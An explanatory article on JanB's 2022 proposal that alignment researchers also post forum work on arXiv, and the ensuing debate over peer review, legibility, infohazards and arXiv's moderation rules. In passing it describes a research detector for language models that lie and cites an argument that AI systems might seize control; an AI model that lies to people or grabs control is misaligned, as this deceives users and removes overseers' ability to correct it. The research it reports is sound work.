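# JanB's "Your Posts Should Be on arXiv" and the debate over where alignment research is published

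## What JanB proposed in August 2022

"Your Posts Should Be on arXiv" is a short post that the LessWrong user JanB published on 25 August 2022. LessWrong is an internet forum where much of the early writing on AI alignment appeared. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. JanB argued that many research posts on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, should also go on arXiv, a free online archive where machine-learning (ML) researchers look for new papers. Alignment researchers disagree about whether to write for academics, but JanB only asked authors to add a second copy on arXiv while continuing to post on the forum.

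### Forums, preprints and peer-reviewed papers

JanB's post appeared on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Anyone who registers can post there, and readers vote on posts and debate them in the comments. The LessWrong team runs the Alignment Forum for technical alignment research, and only approved members can post. According to *AI Alignment Forum*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, the site opened officially on 29 October 2018 and replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum. The Alignment Forum's founders wanted established researchers to discuss new ideas there and newcomers to find a way into the field.

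arXiv holds research papers. Its moderators check whether a submission is a suitable type of paper, and they can reject it, but they do not review it as a journal would. Many of the papers there are preprints, meaning papers that their authors make public before peer review or without it. In peer review, other experts assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. ML researchers publish mainly at conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best known. Authors send in a complete paper months ahead, reviewers criticise it, and the organisers turn most submissions down.

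A forum post has no set form, and its author can publish it as soon as they are ready. Readers then criticize it in public. One commenter on David Krueger's *Publish or perish*, a 2023 appeal to alignment researchers to make their work legible to academics, said that experts discuss journal articles in private, while readers discuss blog posts in public.

The same work can appear as a preprint, a forum post and a peer-reviewed paper, as one of JanB's later projects did. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), an arXiv preprint from September 2023, describes a lie detector for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. After a suspected lie, the detector puts a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions to the model and feeds the answers into a simple statistical classifier. Pacchiardi and colleagues posted the introduction on LessWrong, where readers questioned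 them about it. One reader's question revealed that two prompts had been swapped in a sentence, as JanB acknowledged in *All of JanB's Comments + Replies*, the page that collects his forum comments. The peer-reviewed version (Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2024) was published at ICLR with a slightly narrower definition of lying. The preprint says a model lies when it outputs false statements despite "knowing" the truth, and the conference version adds that the model must have an incentive to do so.

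### Where alignment research appeared in mid-2022

Eleven weeks before JanB's post, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues published a count of the field's writing in *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). They counted 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, or about three posts for every paper. They also collected about 28,000 posts on all subjects from the wider LessWrong site, but used these only as a baseline.

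The two figures come from different procedures. On 21 March 2022, Kirchner and colleagues downloaded every post on the forum and dropped only event announcements. They built the arXiv list by hand, starting with a 2020 bibliography of alignment papers and adding entries from two other bibliographies, a newsletter, and their own reading. The number of arXiv papers on their list fell sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising, so they suspected that the list had missed recent work.

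To check, Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the alignment papers on their list from other papers that those papers cited. They ran it on every paper in arXiv's artificial-intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, more than twice the number of forum posts, and with them included, arXiv's output grew as fast as the forum's. The new figure is also rough, because in testing the classifier ranked a random alignment paper above a random cited paper about three times in four, so some of the 4,621 probably have little to do with alignment. Kirchner and colleagues also chose the cut-off partly by looking at individual papers, and they left out papers filed only in other sections of arXiv.

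So the three-to-one ratio is weak evidence that most alignment research was on the forum. It also compares short posts with full-length papers, and it leaves out 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites and 372 full manuscripts that were never on arXiv.

The division by subject is more useful for judging JanB's proposal. Kirchner and colleagues sorted the posts and papers into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and opening text. Theoretical work on the conceptual foundations of alignment, human values and AI governance tended to appear on the forum. Applied work, both on agents that learn by acting in an environment and on systems such as language models, tended to appear on arXiv. An ML researcher who read only arXiv would have seen a fair amount of applied alignment research in 2022 but missed much of the theory.

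### Who JanB is

JanB is Jan Brauner, who was then a doctoral student at Oxford. A commenter under the post credits "JanBrauner" with an offer to help new arXiv authors, and the account that posted that offer is named JanB. JanB also answers questions about the lie-detection paper as one of its authors. The forum copy of that paper lists Brauner last and has an editorial note signed "I (Jan)".

According to his profile at OATML, an Oxford machine-learning group, Jan Brauner trained as a physician in Germany, took a master's degree in Edinburgh and worked on his doctorate from 2019 to 2024 under the ML researcher Yarin Gal. By August 2022 he had published on COVID-19 policy in scientific journals and had a paper at that year's ICML on choosing which examples to train a model on. He was therefore recommending a kind of publishing he already practised. His university lab also gave him easy access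 to an academic email address and experienced co-authors, which an independent researcher would not have had by default.

In a later comment on a prize for alignment research, JanB complained that its judges had few first-author papers at the top ML conferences. He guessed, without surveying them, that more than 60% of his lab colleagues would draw an unflattering conclusion about the alignment community from the panel, such as that it dismissed peer review or that its backers knew little about ML.

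### The case for arXiv

JanB listed three main benefits of posting to arXiv. First, people can find the work, because arXiv papers show up in Google Scholar, which academics use to search for literature. Second, the work can reach extra readers, because newsletters and recommendation sites such as arXiv Sanity draw on new arXiv papers, and their subscribers may come across a paper without searching for it. Third, an arXiv paper can collect citations, and Google and Google Scholar display the count beside the search result.

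These benefits reinforce one another. Someone outside the alignment community finds the paper through a search or a newsletter, reads it and perhaps cites it. The next person who finds it in a search sees the citation as a reason to open it, and may cite it too. JanB hoped that some of these readers would build on the research and that some would offer criticism the community could not supply itself.

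JanB argued this without giving figures for how many readers or citations a post gains by moving to arXiv. The loop also needs initial citations to start. If nobody outside the community cites a preprint, its count stays at zero, which gives the next searcher no encouragement. The searchability benefit depends less on luck, since the paper only has to be in the index when somebody searches.

JanB also gave two smaller benefits of preprints. The first is that a preprint establishes the author's claim to an idea. JanB worried that if academics did not count forum posts as prior work, someone could extend a post slightly and present the whole as their own contribution, though he said he was unsure about this point. The second is that a preprint is easier to cite. An author writing for an ML conference gains more credibility from citing an arXiv paper than from citing a forum post, and JanB thought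 the same was true for people writing Wikipedia articles about alignment.

JanB acknowledged that a conference paper would bring even more readers and citations than posting to arXiv. He thought the much greater work involved was often worth doing, but he argued for arXiv because it took less effort.

The post's claim that putting work on arXiv takes little effort met the most resistance. JanB wrote that preparing a post could sometimes be as easy as making a PDF of it, and that submitting it would take less than an hour if all went well. Authors who had written in LaTeX, the typesetting system common in mathematics and computer science, would have to send the source file instead. A post that did not look like a research article might need reformatting, and even then arXiv might refuse it. A first-time author might also need an endorsement, or approval from someone who has already published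 on arXiv, although an academic email address sometimes removes the need.

For researchers too busy to do any of this, JanB suggested paying or asking someone else to do it. He named the communications staff of FAR, an AI safety organisation, and offered to share the contact details of a freelancer who had formatted JanB's own publications in LaTeX. When a commenter asked whether others could do the whole job, from choosing the posts to submitting them, JanB replied that they probably could, but it would quite often be worth the author's time anyway.

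### Which posts he had in mind

JanB's proposal was narrower than its title. He said that most LessWrong posts should not be on arXiv and that the bar for submitting there should be higher than for posting on either forum. He thought arXiv was most useful for work meant for readers beyond LessWrong. He illustrated the higher bar with examples rather than saying how to measure it, and warned that the examples reflected what he happened to have read and remembered.

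The conceptual examples are mostly long reports. Joe Carlsmith's assessment of whether power-seeking AI threatens human survival had reached arXiv, but more than a year after it was first published. Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when transformative AI might arrive and Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" were not on arXiv, and JanB thought both should be. He was more tentative about "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, because he had not read it and was going by the name. The list also included two conceptual works that were already on arXiv, a paper on truthful AI by a group that included Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, and an analysis by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika of how AI research affects existential risk.

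Some of JanB's empirical examples were already on arXiv. These were a paper by Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory, on training a language model with inputs designed to make it fail so that its failures would become very rare, the experimental work on truthful AI, and many papers by Hendrycks and his colleagues. JanB thought a forum post comparing people with language models at predicting the next word of a text could also go on arXiv after some edits to make it read more like a scientific paper. The last example was Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum's study of grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training data. Nanda submitted the study to arXiv, which rejected it.

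Six of the eleven entries were already on arXiv when JanB drew up the list, so part of its purpose was to show forum readers that alignment work could belong there. Several of the others were substantial reports that had taken far longer to produce than an ordinary post. This suggests that the proposal concerned only a small number of the forums' most substantial posts, and that most of the 2,138 posts that Kirchner and colleagues counted would have stayed where they were.

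JanB also advised publishing posts in a second venue if they address the whole AI community but do not read like research papers. His example was one of his favourite posts, "Without specific countermeasures", in which Cotra argued that the simplest route to transformative AI would probably end with AI systems seizing control. He doubted that the post would fit on arXiv, though he did not think it crazy to try. The other venues he suggested ranged in effort and prestige from Towards Data Science, a website for practitioners, at the low end to the magazine *MIT Technology Review* at the high end.

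### What he changed after the comments

JanB revised the post in response to readers, making it more cautious about the work involved. The original version, which Nanda quoted in a comment, said without qualification that submitting "can be as easy as creating a pdf of your post". Nanda had tried that with the grokking study and reported that it was refused. JanB's sentence now begins "Sometimes, I think", and a new paragraph warns that a post may need reformatting and may still be rejected. JanB also added a note to the grokking entry on his list, saying he was surprised.

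Other passages must also be later additions, because they draw on the discussion. One is a quotation from David Holmes, a commenter with 28 papers on arXiv who usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit one. Others point to advice from Hendrycks and to further examples from David Manheim, another researcher who had turned forum posts into preprints. The paragraph on endorsement is probably an addition too, because when a commenter raised the rule, JanB answered that he "had forgotten about this" and offered to endorse people himself.

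The argument over the wording continued after the revisions. JanB objected to a claim that arXiv's moderators had said quite explicitly that they did not want forum posts, and he called one critic's quotation from his text adversarial because it left out the warning about formatting. Raemon, another LessWrong user, replied that the warning had seemed to be about surface style. Raemon thought readers could miss that a suitable post might represent a hundred or more hours of research, and wanted the opening to make clear which posts JanB meant.

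## Whether alignment researchers should write for academics

JanB and Raemon had that exchange under David Krueger's *Publish or perish*. Krueger, an AI professor, asked more of alignment researchers than JanB did. He wanted them to write their work up as ML papers and submit it to ML venues. His main critic in the comments agreed that some alignment work should reach ML researchers, but disagreed with him about how much research publishing this way would displace and whether researchers were already judging that tradeoff correctly.

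### Krueger's dialogue

Krueger condensed a few conversations from the previous year into one stylised exchange between himself and alignment researchers outside universities and the big AI companies. Their community gathers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and in effective altruism. Krueger tells them to write up their research properly and try to publish it. They answer that this takes a lot of effort and that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Krueger replies that they could achieve more by reaching people they don't know, some of whom may have valuable expertise, and that ML researchers are taking the risks more seriously as AI improves. They agree but say they don't know how to write ML papers. When he suggests learning or hiring help, they say they are too busy and nobody wants to.

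Krueger concluded that the researchers lacked an incentive to write for academics. He proposed making their funding conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that people outside the community can follow and judge.

Krueger wrote both halves of the dialogue, so it is weak evidence of how common these reasons are. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a magazine article on the field's distance from academia, separately supports the complaint about time. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considered a very long time in AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to stand around writing.

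One commenter disliked the funding proposal, arguing that funders can pay anyone to do almost anything, so the proposal makes sense only if papers are worth more than what the researchers would otherwise produce. The commenter also doubted that another dozen academics would change much, since thousands already depend on producing legible work. Someone replied that nobody was funding those thousands to produce the right kind of work. That answers the doubt about numbers, but not whether the papers would be worth more than the work they displaced.

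### Whether researchers are protecting a moat

Krueger also offered what he called a cynical explanation, that not publishing is a good way to build a moat around one's research. He wrote that newcomers then have to talk to the people already in the area, who can act as gatekeepers. Those people also don't have to worry that someone more skilled will tear their work apart or overtake it.

A commenter objected that newcomers only have to follow a link to the Alignment Forum, where anyone can read the research for free. The commenter thought that if anything kept outsiders away, it was the paywalls and cryptic prose of academic journals. Another objection was that staying out of journals is a poor way for researchers to protect their position, because they risk having their ideas stolen and lose citations and recognition. Daniel Kokotajlo, another LessWrong user, accepted the researchers' own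 explanation that they had considered the work of formatting papers for academia and decided it was not worth doing.

Krueger answered that motives are complex and that motivated reasoning almost certainly affected the decision. A commenter replied that this was possible, but that a moat was not needed to explain the decision. The commenter said the costs might really be too high, or researchers might exaggerate them because academic writing and publishing are boring and frustrating. Krueger then said that the researchers' behaviour created a moat and that more competition would push them to write more clearly. He did not necessarily mean that anyone was trying to create a moat, even subconsciously.

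Tedium explains the behaviour better than a wish to guard a moat. In the comments on JanB's post, several authors asked the LessWrong team to finish a tool for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs, and Neel Nanda was paying someone to typeset the grokking study. A researcher guarding a moat would have no reason to want publishing made easier. These commenters are not a fair sample, since people who comment on a post in favour of arXiv probably want their work there more than most. Krueger's narrower claim can still be true, however. If outsiders cannot follow a forum post, its author faces less competition, whatever the reason for writing it that way.

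### Who bears the cost and who benefits

The most detailed argument against Krueger came from a commenter who was apparently Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain's algorithms. Byrnes said that getting a paper into an ML conference takes time away from other work, and that whether this is worthwhile depends on the person and the project. He did not find it obvious that almost everyone was erring in the same direction, as Krueger seemed to assume.

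David Manheim gave a reason to expect such a shared mistake. In a comment collected in *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies*, he argued that publication is a public good, because the author does the work and most of the benefit goes to other people. An author who counts only personal gains won't write a paper if the effort outweighs those gains, even when the added benefit to others would make it worth writing.

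The public-good argument works best against researchers who count only their own gains. When Kokotajlo said that researchers did not think writing for academics was worth it, Manheim asked, "Worth it to whom?" Kokotajlo answered that they meant worth it to the world, though some might be more self-interested. Researchers who already count the benefit to others can still underestimate it, but the argument does not show that they do. Research is also a public good, so an author who gives up research to write a paper may be replacing one benefit to others with another.

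Byrnes made a similar point by distinguishing actual progress from signs of progress that others can easily see. Grants, jobs and status come from the signs, and a paper can provide those with little or no actual progress. He therefore thought everyone already had an incentive to work too little on actual progress compared with the signs of it. Academics complain that their colleagues oversell results, chase fashionable topics and split one finding into several papers.

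Byrnes then guessed at the model behind Manheim's argument, which had three more activities:

- C: figuring things out
- D: communicating those things to people worried about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival
- E: communicating those things to ML researchers

Researchers who get all their funding and status from the existential-risk community may have little incentive to do E. Byrnes agreed that E was worth some effort, but leaned towards thinking the community already did too much of it, so an extra hour would do more good elsewhere. For some projects, he thought, getting into an ML conference would cut C and D by half or more. The loss would be greater if the need to publish changed what people chose to study.

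Byrnes did not expect ML researchers to lose touch with the field as a result, since Krueger and other academics worried about existential risk were already explaining the work to ML colleagues and would keep doing so. He expected good ideas to spread through them, or through ML researchers who became interested and gradually learned the jargon. He compared alignment to climate modelling, where he would want specialists to spend most of their time improving models with other specialists, in their own jargon, while other people wrote the popular books.

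Manheim thought the shortage began with forum posts that were not clear enough even for their own community. If people wrote those posts more carefully, he argued, adapting them for ML researchers would take far less work. He agreed that people put too much effort into legible signs of progress, but warned that researchers can easily convince themselves they are making actual progress when reviewers would quickly show that the work was incomplete or repeated something they had never read. He also worried that people who had never written a peer-reviewed paper could not judge the trade-off and might never learn the skills needed to move to academic venues.

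The disagreement is largely about whether the extra work on a paper contributes to research. That work takes time from research if it mostly satisfies reviewers, as Byrnes feared, but some of it is research if it makes authors check earlier work and find gaps in their reasoning. Manheim, who wrote for both journals and forums, said that reviewed work required him to think more clearly, though he agreed that the unnecessary burdens were heavy. His view and Byrnes's estimate that research might fall by half were both personal judgements, and Byrnes applied his estimate only to some people and projects.

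### Whether outsiders can find and follow forum posts

Two commenters in Krueger's thread described trouble that ML readers had with forum research. One, who had an academic background and worked in mainstream ML, had been frustrated as a student by papers written to impress reviewers, but often found research on LessWrong even harder to understand. ML colleagues who did not specialise in safety had told this commenter the same. The other had shown LessWrong articles to people in ML. Some did not recognise the author and assumed there was a reason they had not heard of them. Others said they could not tell whether the argument was wrong because it had too little connection to code or mathematics.

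Byrnes disagreed that posts are generally harder to read than papers. ML researchers often publish a blog post alongside a paper because the post is easier to follow. He thought anyone able to write an ML paper could write a jargon-free post in far less time, with a comparable chance of reaching ML readers. The readers' complaints are consistent with this, since they concern posts written for insiders, and suggest that many authors had not written an accessible version.

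Byrnes cited his own experience with neuroscientists as evidence. He wrote some posts specifically for them, emailed researchers whose papers he discussed, and asked some for comments before publishing. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the same time on peer-reviewed papers. Researchers sometimes told him he might be the first person outside their collaborators and referees to have read their papers closely. Manheim replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a PhD, while early-career researchers without more recognizable credentials would struggle to be taken seriously. Byrnes gave no figures, so his experience shows that direct contact can work for a determined researcher, but not how well it would work for others.

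Some readers find research only through academic databases. A commenter on JanB's post had worked as a research consultant, summarizing evidence for decision makers in industry and government, and had almost always excluded work that was not indexed in Google Scholar or a publication repository. Clearer writing would not help an unindexed post reach such a reader.

In *Why you should publish your research in academic fashion*, Waschke-Wischedag (2023) made JanB's point about searchability to the effective altruism movement as a whole. He added that people who publish only on a forum or personal website are less likely to be invited into policy debates, because officials value academic credentials. They also miss free comments from journal reviewers, who he thought might catch errors. He cited an influential forum post on interest rates and advanced AI that he thought many economists would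 have rejected.

Waschke-Wischedag also suspected that status was involved. He quoted a researcher who had published on a personal website partly because he was "in a position to not care about" journals. Waschke-Wischedag suggested that being able to ignore academic prestige might itself bring prestige among effective altruists and LessWrong users. He called this explanation very speculative.

Several people doubted that academic publication brings more readers. One commenter on JanB's post said that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum already top web searches on AI safety topics, and that PDFs are less convenient to search and browse. A critic of Waschke-Wischedag's post claimed that almost nobody reads most academic papers and that a careful forum post probably gets about ten times as many readers as a paper that took the same effort.

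An academic replied that the fair comparison was with a paper also linked on the forum, which could reach both audiences. The critic answered that linking to a long PDF loses about 80% of forum readers. Another commenter estimated that peer-reviewed papers average about 30 citations and get ten to a hundred times as many reads, which would give a typical paper hundreds or thousands of reads. But a few heavily cited papers can raise the average well above what most papers receive.

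These estimates don't settle which format reaches more people. The academic also pointed out that one leading expert who engages with a piece of research may be worth more than many casual readers. Another participant suggested testing whether policymakers judge the same content differently as a preprint and as a forum post, which would measure credibility better than reader counts do.

### Open comments or peer review

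Some commenters thought academics should copy the Alignment Forum. One, who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas" when readers could respond in the comments. The commenter wrote that people had proposed a similar system for neuroscience in about 2003, partly so that reviewers could get credit for their work, but that the field was too attached to its journals to change. Tags could separate long, rigorous work from quick notes.

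Byrnes (2024), in *Some (problematic) aesthetics of what constitutes good work in academia*, argued that reviewers also favour work that seems novel, addresses a fashionable topic and shows obvious effort, even when something plainer would help readers more. One of his examples was an idea about AI alignment that the researcher Abram Demski explained in a couple of sentences in a 2018 blog post. A few months later, a group at Google DeepMind published a 36-page paper on arXiv that, according to Byrnes, made basically the same point with simulated environments and diagrams. He accepted that the extra pages added something, but argued that Demski's sentences would have helped most of the paper's readers at least as much and that no peer-reviewed venue could have published them.

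Byrnes also quoted an interview in which the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky discussed David Roodman's review of research on prisons and crime. Roodman re-examined the main studies and found fatal flaws in about half of the best ones. He concluded that the United States could reduce imprisonment somewhat with no expected effect on crime. Many journals rejected the review. Karnofsky saw this as a sign that academia values new findings over careful checks of old ones.

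Byrnes prefers blogs and selected these examples himself, and one of them needed a correction. He had suggested that academic conventions lengthened a paper by Rohin Shah, Stuart Russell and colleagues, but Shah said a blog version would not have been much shorter. Still, the examples show how authors can spend time on things that do little for readers. They are a stronger argument against conference and journal review than against arXiv, where authors do not have to satisfy referees.

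Forum comments come only from people who read the forum, and they may not know the relevant outside literature. Kokotajlo had defended the researchers' stated motives, but he agreed that more of them should make their work publishable. He wrote that the plan had been to do the research first and communicate it when the time was right, and that there was now no time left to wait.

### Whether wider publication could speed up dangerous work

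Another objection is that reaching more AI researchers could do harm. One writer on the EA Forum argued that alignment researchers should share ideas about AI only privately, with colleagues they trust. The writer used the term "exfohazard" for information that does harm when it spreads.

Far more people work on making AI powerful than on making it safe, they have more money, and the writer thinks their problem is easier. A published idea may therefore help them more than it helps alignment researchers, even if its author meant it for safety. The writer wanted authors to ask whether an idea helps alignment more than capabilities (what AI systems can do), and thought the answer was almost never yes.

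The writer argued that drawing more attention to a known idea can still cause harm, so this objection applies to JanB's proposal even though LessWrong posts are already public. On that view, arXiv's larger audience of ML researchers, the main benefit JanB described, is also what makes posting there dangerous. The same reasoning applies to forum posts. The writer wanted most AI research kept off the forums too, and advised people with nowhere private to share an idea to keep it to themselves.

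The objection is strongest for research that could improve AI systems, such as a method for finding out how a model works. It is weaker for a report arguing that AI might threaten human survival, though the writer warned that even calling an idea dangerous can draw attention to its power. The writer gave no example of published alignment research that had sped up dangerous work. Under JanB's post, one reader said that some authors avoid publicising reports for this reason, while another thought the risk from using arXiv was negligible. Authors have to judge the risk of each piece, because a blanket rule against publishing would also keep useful results from other alignment researchers.

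### Where the two sides agree

Apart from those who want the research kept private, both sides accept arXiv as a reasonable choice for some work. Manheim said he "unambiguously" endorsed starting there, because authors get many of the benefits of publication without the drawbacks of review. Byrnes, on the other side, wrote that if the style and citability of academic papers are useful, an author can get them from arXiv in much less time than peer review takes, and he thought that was a great choice in some cases. Waschke-Wischedag also recommended preprints in response to the complaint that journals are slow.

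Manheim thought that people who had never published through peer review should do so at least once, partly because arXiv brings less feedback than peer review. He suggested posting a paper on arXiv and also submitting it to a journal, then reading the reviewers' comments before deciding whether finishing the process was worth the effort.

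## What it takes to put a forum post on arXiv, and what it brings

Manheim advised authors to start with arXiv, where moderators screen submissions but referees don't review them. Some people who described trying this needed minutes, while others needed more than a hundred hours. Two paid for help converting their posts, without success. arXiv has tightened its rules since JanB wrote, and the changes affect conceptual work most.

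### The steps of a submission

A new author first needs an account and usually an endorsement. The endorser must have submitted a certain number of papers in the same area of arXiv between three months and five years ago. The author sends the endorser a six-character code, which the endorser enters on a form. Endorsers should either know the author or look at the paper. They have to check that the paper suits the subject and that the author knows the basics of the field, but not that the paper is correct. An author without contacts can open a related paper on arXiv, follow a link to see which of its authors may endorse, and write to one of them.

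The author then chooses a subject class, one of the sections arXiv sorts papers into. David Holmes, the commenter who posts there often, warned that some classes attract more junk and so get stricter moderation. He also advised listing a paper in few classes, because each one's moderators will see it. Dan Hendrycks suggested putting conceptual and philosophical pieces in "Computers and Society". He thought technical work on deep learning should go under machine learning, computer vision or language, and that filing it only under artificial intelligence was a mistake.

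arXiv's *Submission Guidelines* list LaTeX source as the preferred format and prohibit PDFs made from LaTeX. A PDF made in a word processor can be accepted, as one commenter found after formatting a Word document to look like LaTeX output. Under the guidelines, authors should normally submit their own papers, and third parties may do so only under limited conditions. This limits the outsourcing JanB and others suggested, since a freelancer can prepare the file but usually shouldn't submit it.

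Volunteer expert moderators then check the paper. If they see no problem, they do nothing and the paper goes online, as happens with the vast majority of submissions, according to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators* page. Moderators can reject work that is unoriginal, insignificant, carelessly prepared or too informal in tone. *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces, proposals for future research, course projects and very short work among the content arXiv typically refuses. A large share of forum posts would fit one of these categories.

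Moderators don't give authors feedback. arXiv now hears appeals, although one commenter under JanB's post wrote that authors cannot appeal. It may insist that a journal accept the paper first. It also warns that people whose work it has declined should expect closer scrutiny next time, so a careless first submission can make later ones harder.

### What authors spent, and whether arXiv took the paper

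Holmes's figure of 15 minutes covers only the last step, for someone who already has a finished paper and an endorsement. He had never had a paper delayed, but he had also never posted in arXiv's computer-science section, where most alignment work goes.

Hendrycks was much more demanding. As a rule of thumb, he said, a blog post that took less than 300 hours to create probably should not go on arXiv. Even long hours, a suitable topic and correct formatting might not be enough. Moderators had reminded some professors that they would probably reject papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project, and Hendrycks thought most people's first research project would fall short too. He favoured putting the community's best work on arXiv, but worried that many weak submissions would annoy the moderators.

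The best-documented conversion is Issa Rice and Manheim's paper on why some researchers work on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal AI agent would reason and act. Rice first posted the material on the Alignment Forum and guessed that writing the post took less than 20 hours, not counting reading and thinking done for a larger project. Rice then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. Manheim estimated that he added another 20 to 60 hours and put the total at about 150, which surprised him.

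By those figures, converting the post took at least five times as long as writing it. Manheim thought much of the extra time improved the work, because it went into writing more, making figures and adding citations. He didn't think the work improved from making the prose more scholarly or struggling with LaTeX margins and the code for the diagrams. Neither author recorded how much time went to the useful tasks and how much to the useless ones, so the log is not enough to settle the argument between Manheim and Byrnes.

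Manheim described two other conversions. One was "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law", which he wrote with Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It distinguishes several forms of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. The other was the final report of MTAIR, a project that modelled the risks of advanced AI. These cases and the two that arXiv refused compare as follows.

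| Work | Cost of converting it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations paper (Rice and Manheim) | About 110 to 150 hours | On arXiv |
| Goodhart paper (Manheim and Garrabrant) | About 100 hours, shared among several people | On arXiv |
| MTAIR report | A few dozen hours of paid editing, about $2,000 | On arXiv |
| Grokking analysis (Nanda and Lieberum) | A printed PDF, then about $200 for a LaTeX version | Rejected twice |
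| "Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety" (Byrnes) | Paid help with conversion scripts | Rejected |

The MTAIR report took little work to convert because the project behind it had already taken at least a thousand hours, and probably closer to three thousand. The report was not written in LaTeX and its diagrams were pasted in as screenshots, but arXiv accepted it. arXiv also accepted the agent foundations paper, with about half of Hendrycks's 300 hours. His figure is therefore better read as advice about which posts deserve a place on arXiv than as the minimum moderators require.

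Nanda's rejections are harder to explain. After arXiv refused the printed PDF of his grokking post, Hendrycks blamed the formatting, reporting that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, had apparently liked the content. JanB agreed that a proper layout would probably solve the problem. Nanda then submitted the typeset version, and arXiv rejected that too, without giving a reason. He gave up for the time being and saw this as evidence against the claim that getting a post onto arXiv is easy, though he still thought it might be worth the effort.

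Byrnes had turned a series of posts on brain-like AI into a single PDF, and arXiv gave him no reason either. He was reluctant to speculate but listed some possible reasons: the document had one column and did not use LaTeX, it had a casual tone and some funny pictures, and its content was interdisciplinary and light on mathematics.

### Whether JanB understated the difficulty

Raemon thought JanB's line about making a PDF might be technically true on rare occasions but was "basically false in practice". Another participant in that thread said the difficulty was overstated. This person had seen papers with ordinary formatting in arXiv's machine-learning section that clearly came from the alignment community, and suspected that moderators had refused other submissions because their authors had converted them in a hurry.

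The table gives some support to that suspicion. The three works that arXiv accepted had all been substantially rewritten or edited, while Nanda and Byrnes had mainly changed the format of existing text. But there are only five cases, all reported by people commenting on a post about this question. Nanda's second rejection also suggests that layout was not the only problem, or that the result depends partly on which moderator handles the paper.

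One commenter claimed that arXiv's moderators were especially hostile to independent researchers without a doctorate. Manheim had posted papers without trouble while unaffiliated and, as far as he remembered, without mentioning his PhD. arXiv had even accepted a paper of his that he considered "poorly researched garbage". He guessed that moderators would be unlikely to flag any alignment post with more than 25 upvotes on the Alignment Forum or 100 on LessWrong. But upvotes reflect what forum readers like, and those readers don't penalise a post for its jokes or layout.

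JanB's estimate of under an hour holds for a post that already reads like a paper and whose author is already established on arXiv. He maintained that such posts were not extremely rare among those that belonged on arXiv. For other posts, Manheim's figure of about a hundred hours is a better guide.

### What a place on arXiv brought

In August 2022 Manheim reported that other authors had cited the Goodhart paper 7 times in its first year and 50 more times since. He thought the exposure had been very worthwhile. The agent foundations paper and the MTAIR report had been on arXiv since the previous year, but Google had not yet indexed any citations of either. So only the Goodhart paper had started the loop of readers and citations that JanB hoped for, and its citations took more than a year to pick up.

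Those counts don't show how much arXiv contributed. Manheim pushed to make the Goodhart post into a paper because he thought it deserved one, and a good idea with a memorable name might have been cited anyway. Simple comparisons between papers on arXiv and papers elsewhere have the same problem, because authors are more willing to take trouble over their best work and established researchers routinely post preprints. Such papers would attract more citations even if arXiv brought them no readers. A preprint also goes online earlier than the published version, which gives it more time to collect citations.

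A comparison can reduce these distortions by matching papers on the authors' reputation, the venue and the time since release. It cannot fully match them on quality, which is hard to measure in advance and probably decides both whether an author bothers with arXiv and how many people cite the result. Researchers could run a cleaner test by taking a batch of strong forum posts, converting a random half into arXiv papers, and counting the citations of both halves some years later.

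Some benefits don't depend on citations. Manheim conceded that the agent foundations paper got less attention than technical work, but valued it as a more authoritative reference for previously scattered arguments. Another commenter pointed out that linking to LessWrong signals membership in a group that outsiders may find somewhat weird, while an arXiv paper lets readers take the content at face value.

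arXiv does not supply the criticism that JanB also hoped for, at least not reliably. The paper that Manheim called garbage was about "dynamic safety envelopes", and he had not realised when he posted it that Paul Christiano and others had already gone further on the same topics. The moderators let it through. He later concluded that it should not have been there.

Several items on JanB's list eventually reached arXiv as new papers. Nanda and several co-authors developed the grokking analysis into a full paper, which appeared on arXiv and at ICLR in 2023. The comparison of people and language models at predicting the next word became an arXiv paper in December 2022. Ngo and two ML researchers wrote a new paper explaining the alignment problem in terms of deep learning, which went from arXiv to ICLR in 2024. Research that arXiv has refused can still appear there later, as the grokking analysis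 did, but the successful version took far more work than the $200 conversion.

### How arXiv's rules have tightened

In October 2025, arXiv began requiring computer-science review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before it would consider them. Review articles survey existing research, and position papers argue for a view instead of reporting new results. Authors must include proof of the review. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them written with language models and "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing policy, because officially it had never routinely accepted these papers, though its moderators had let in good ones, often by researchers they knew.

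For conceptual alignment posts, this reverses the order JanB had in mind, because an author whose paper counts as a position paper must now get it through a journal or conference before posting it on arXiv. A moderator could plausibly put Carlsmith's assessment of power-seeking AI and Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" in that category. The rule doesn't affect papers that report experiments or prove theorems, so it adds to the division that Kirchner and colleagues found in 2022 between applied work on arXiv and theory on the forum.

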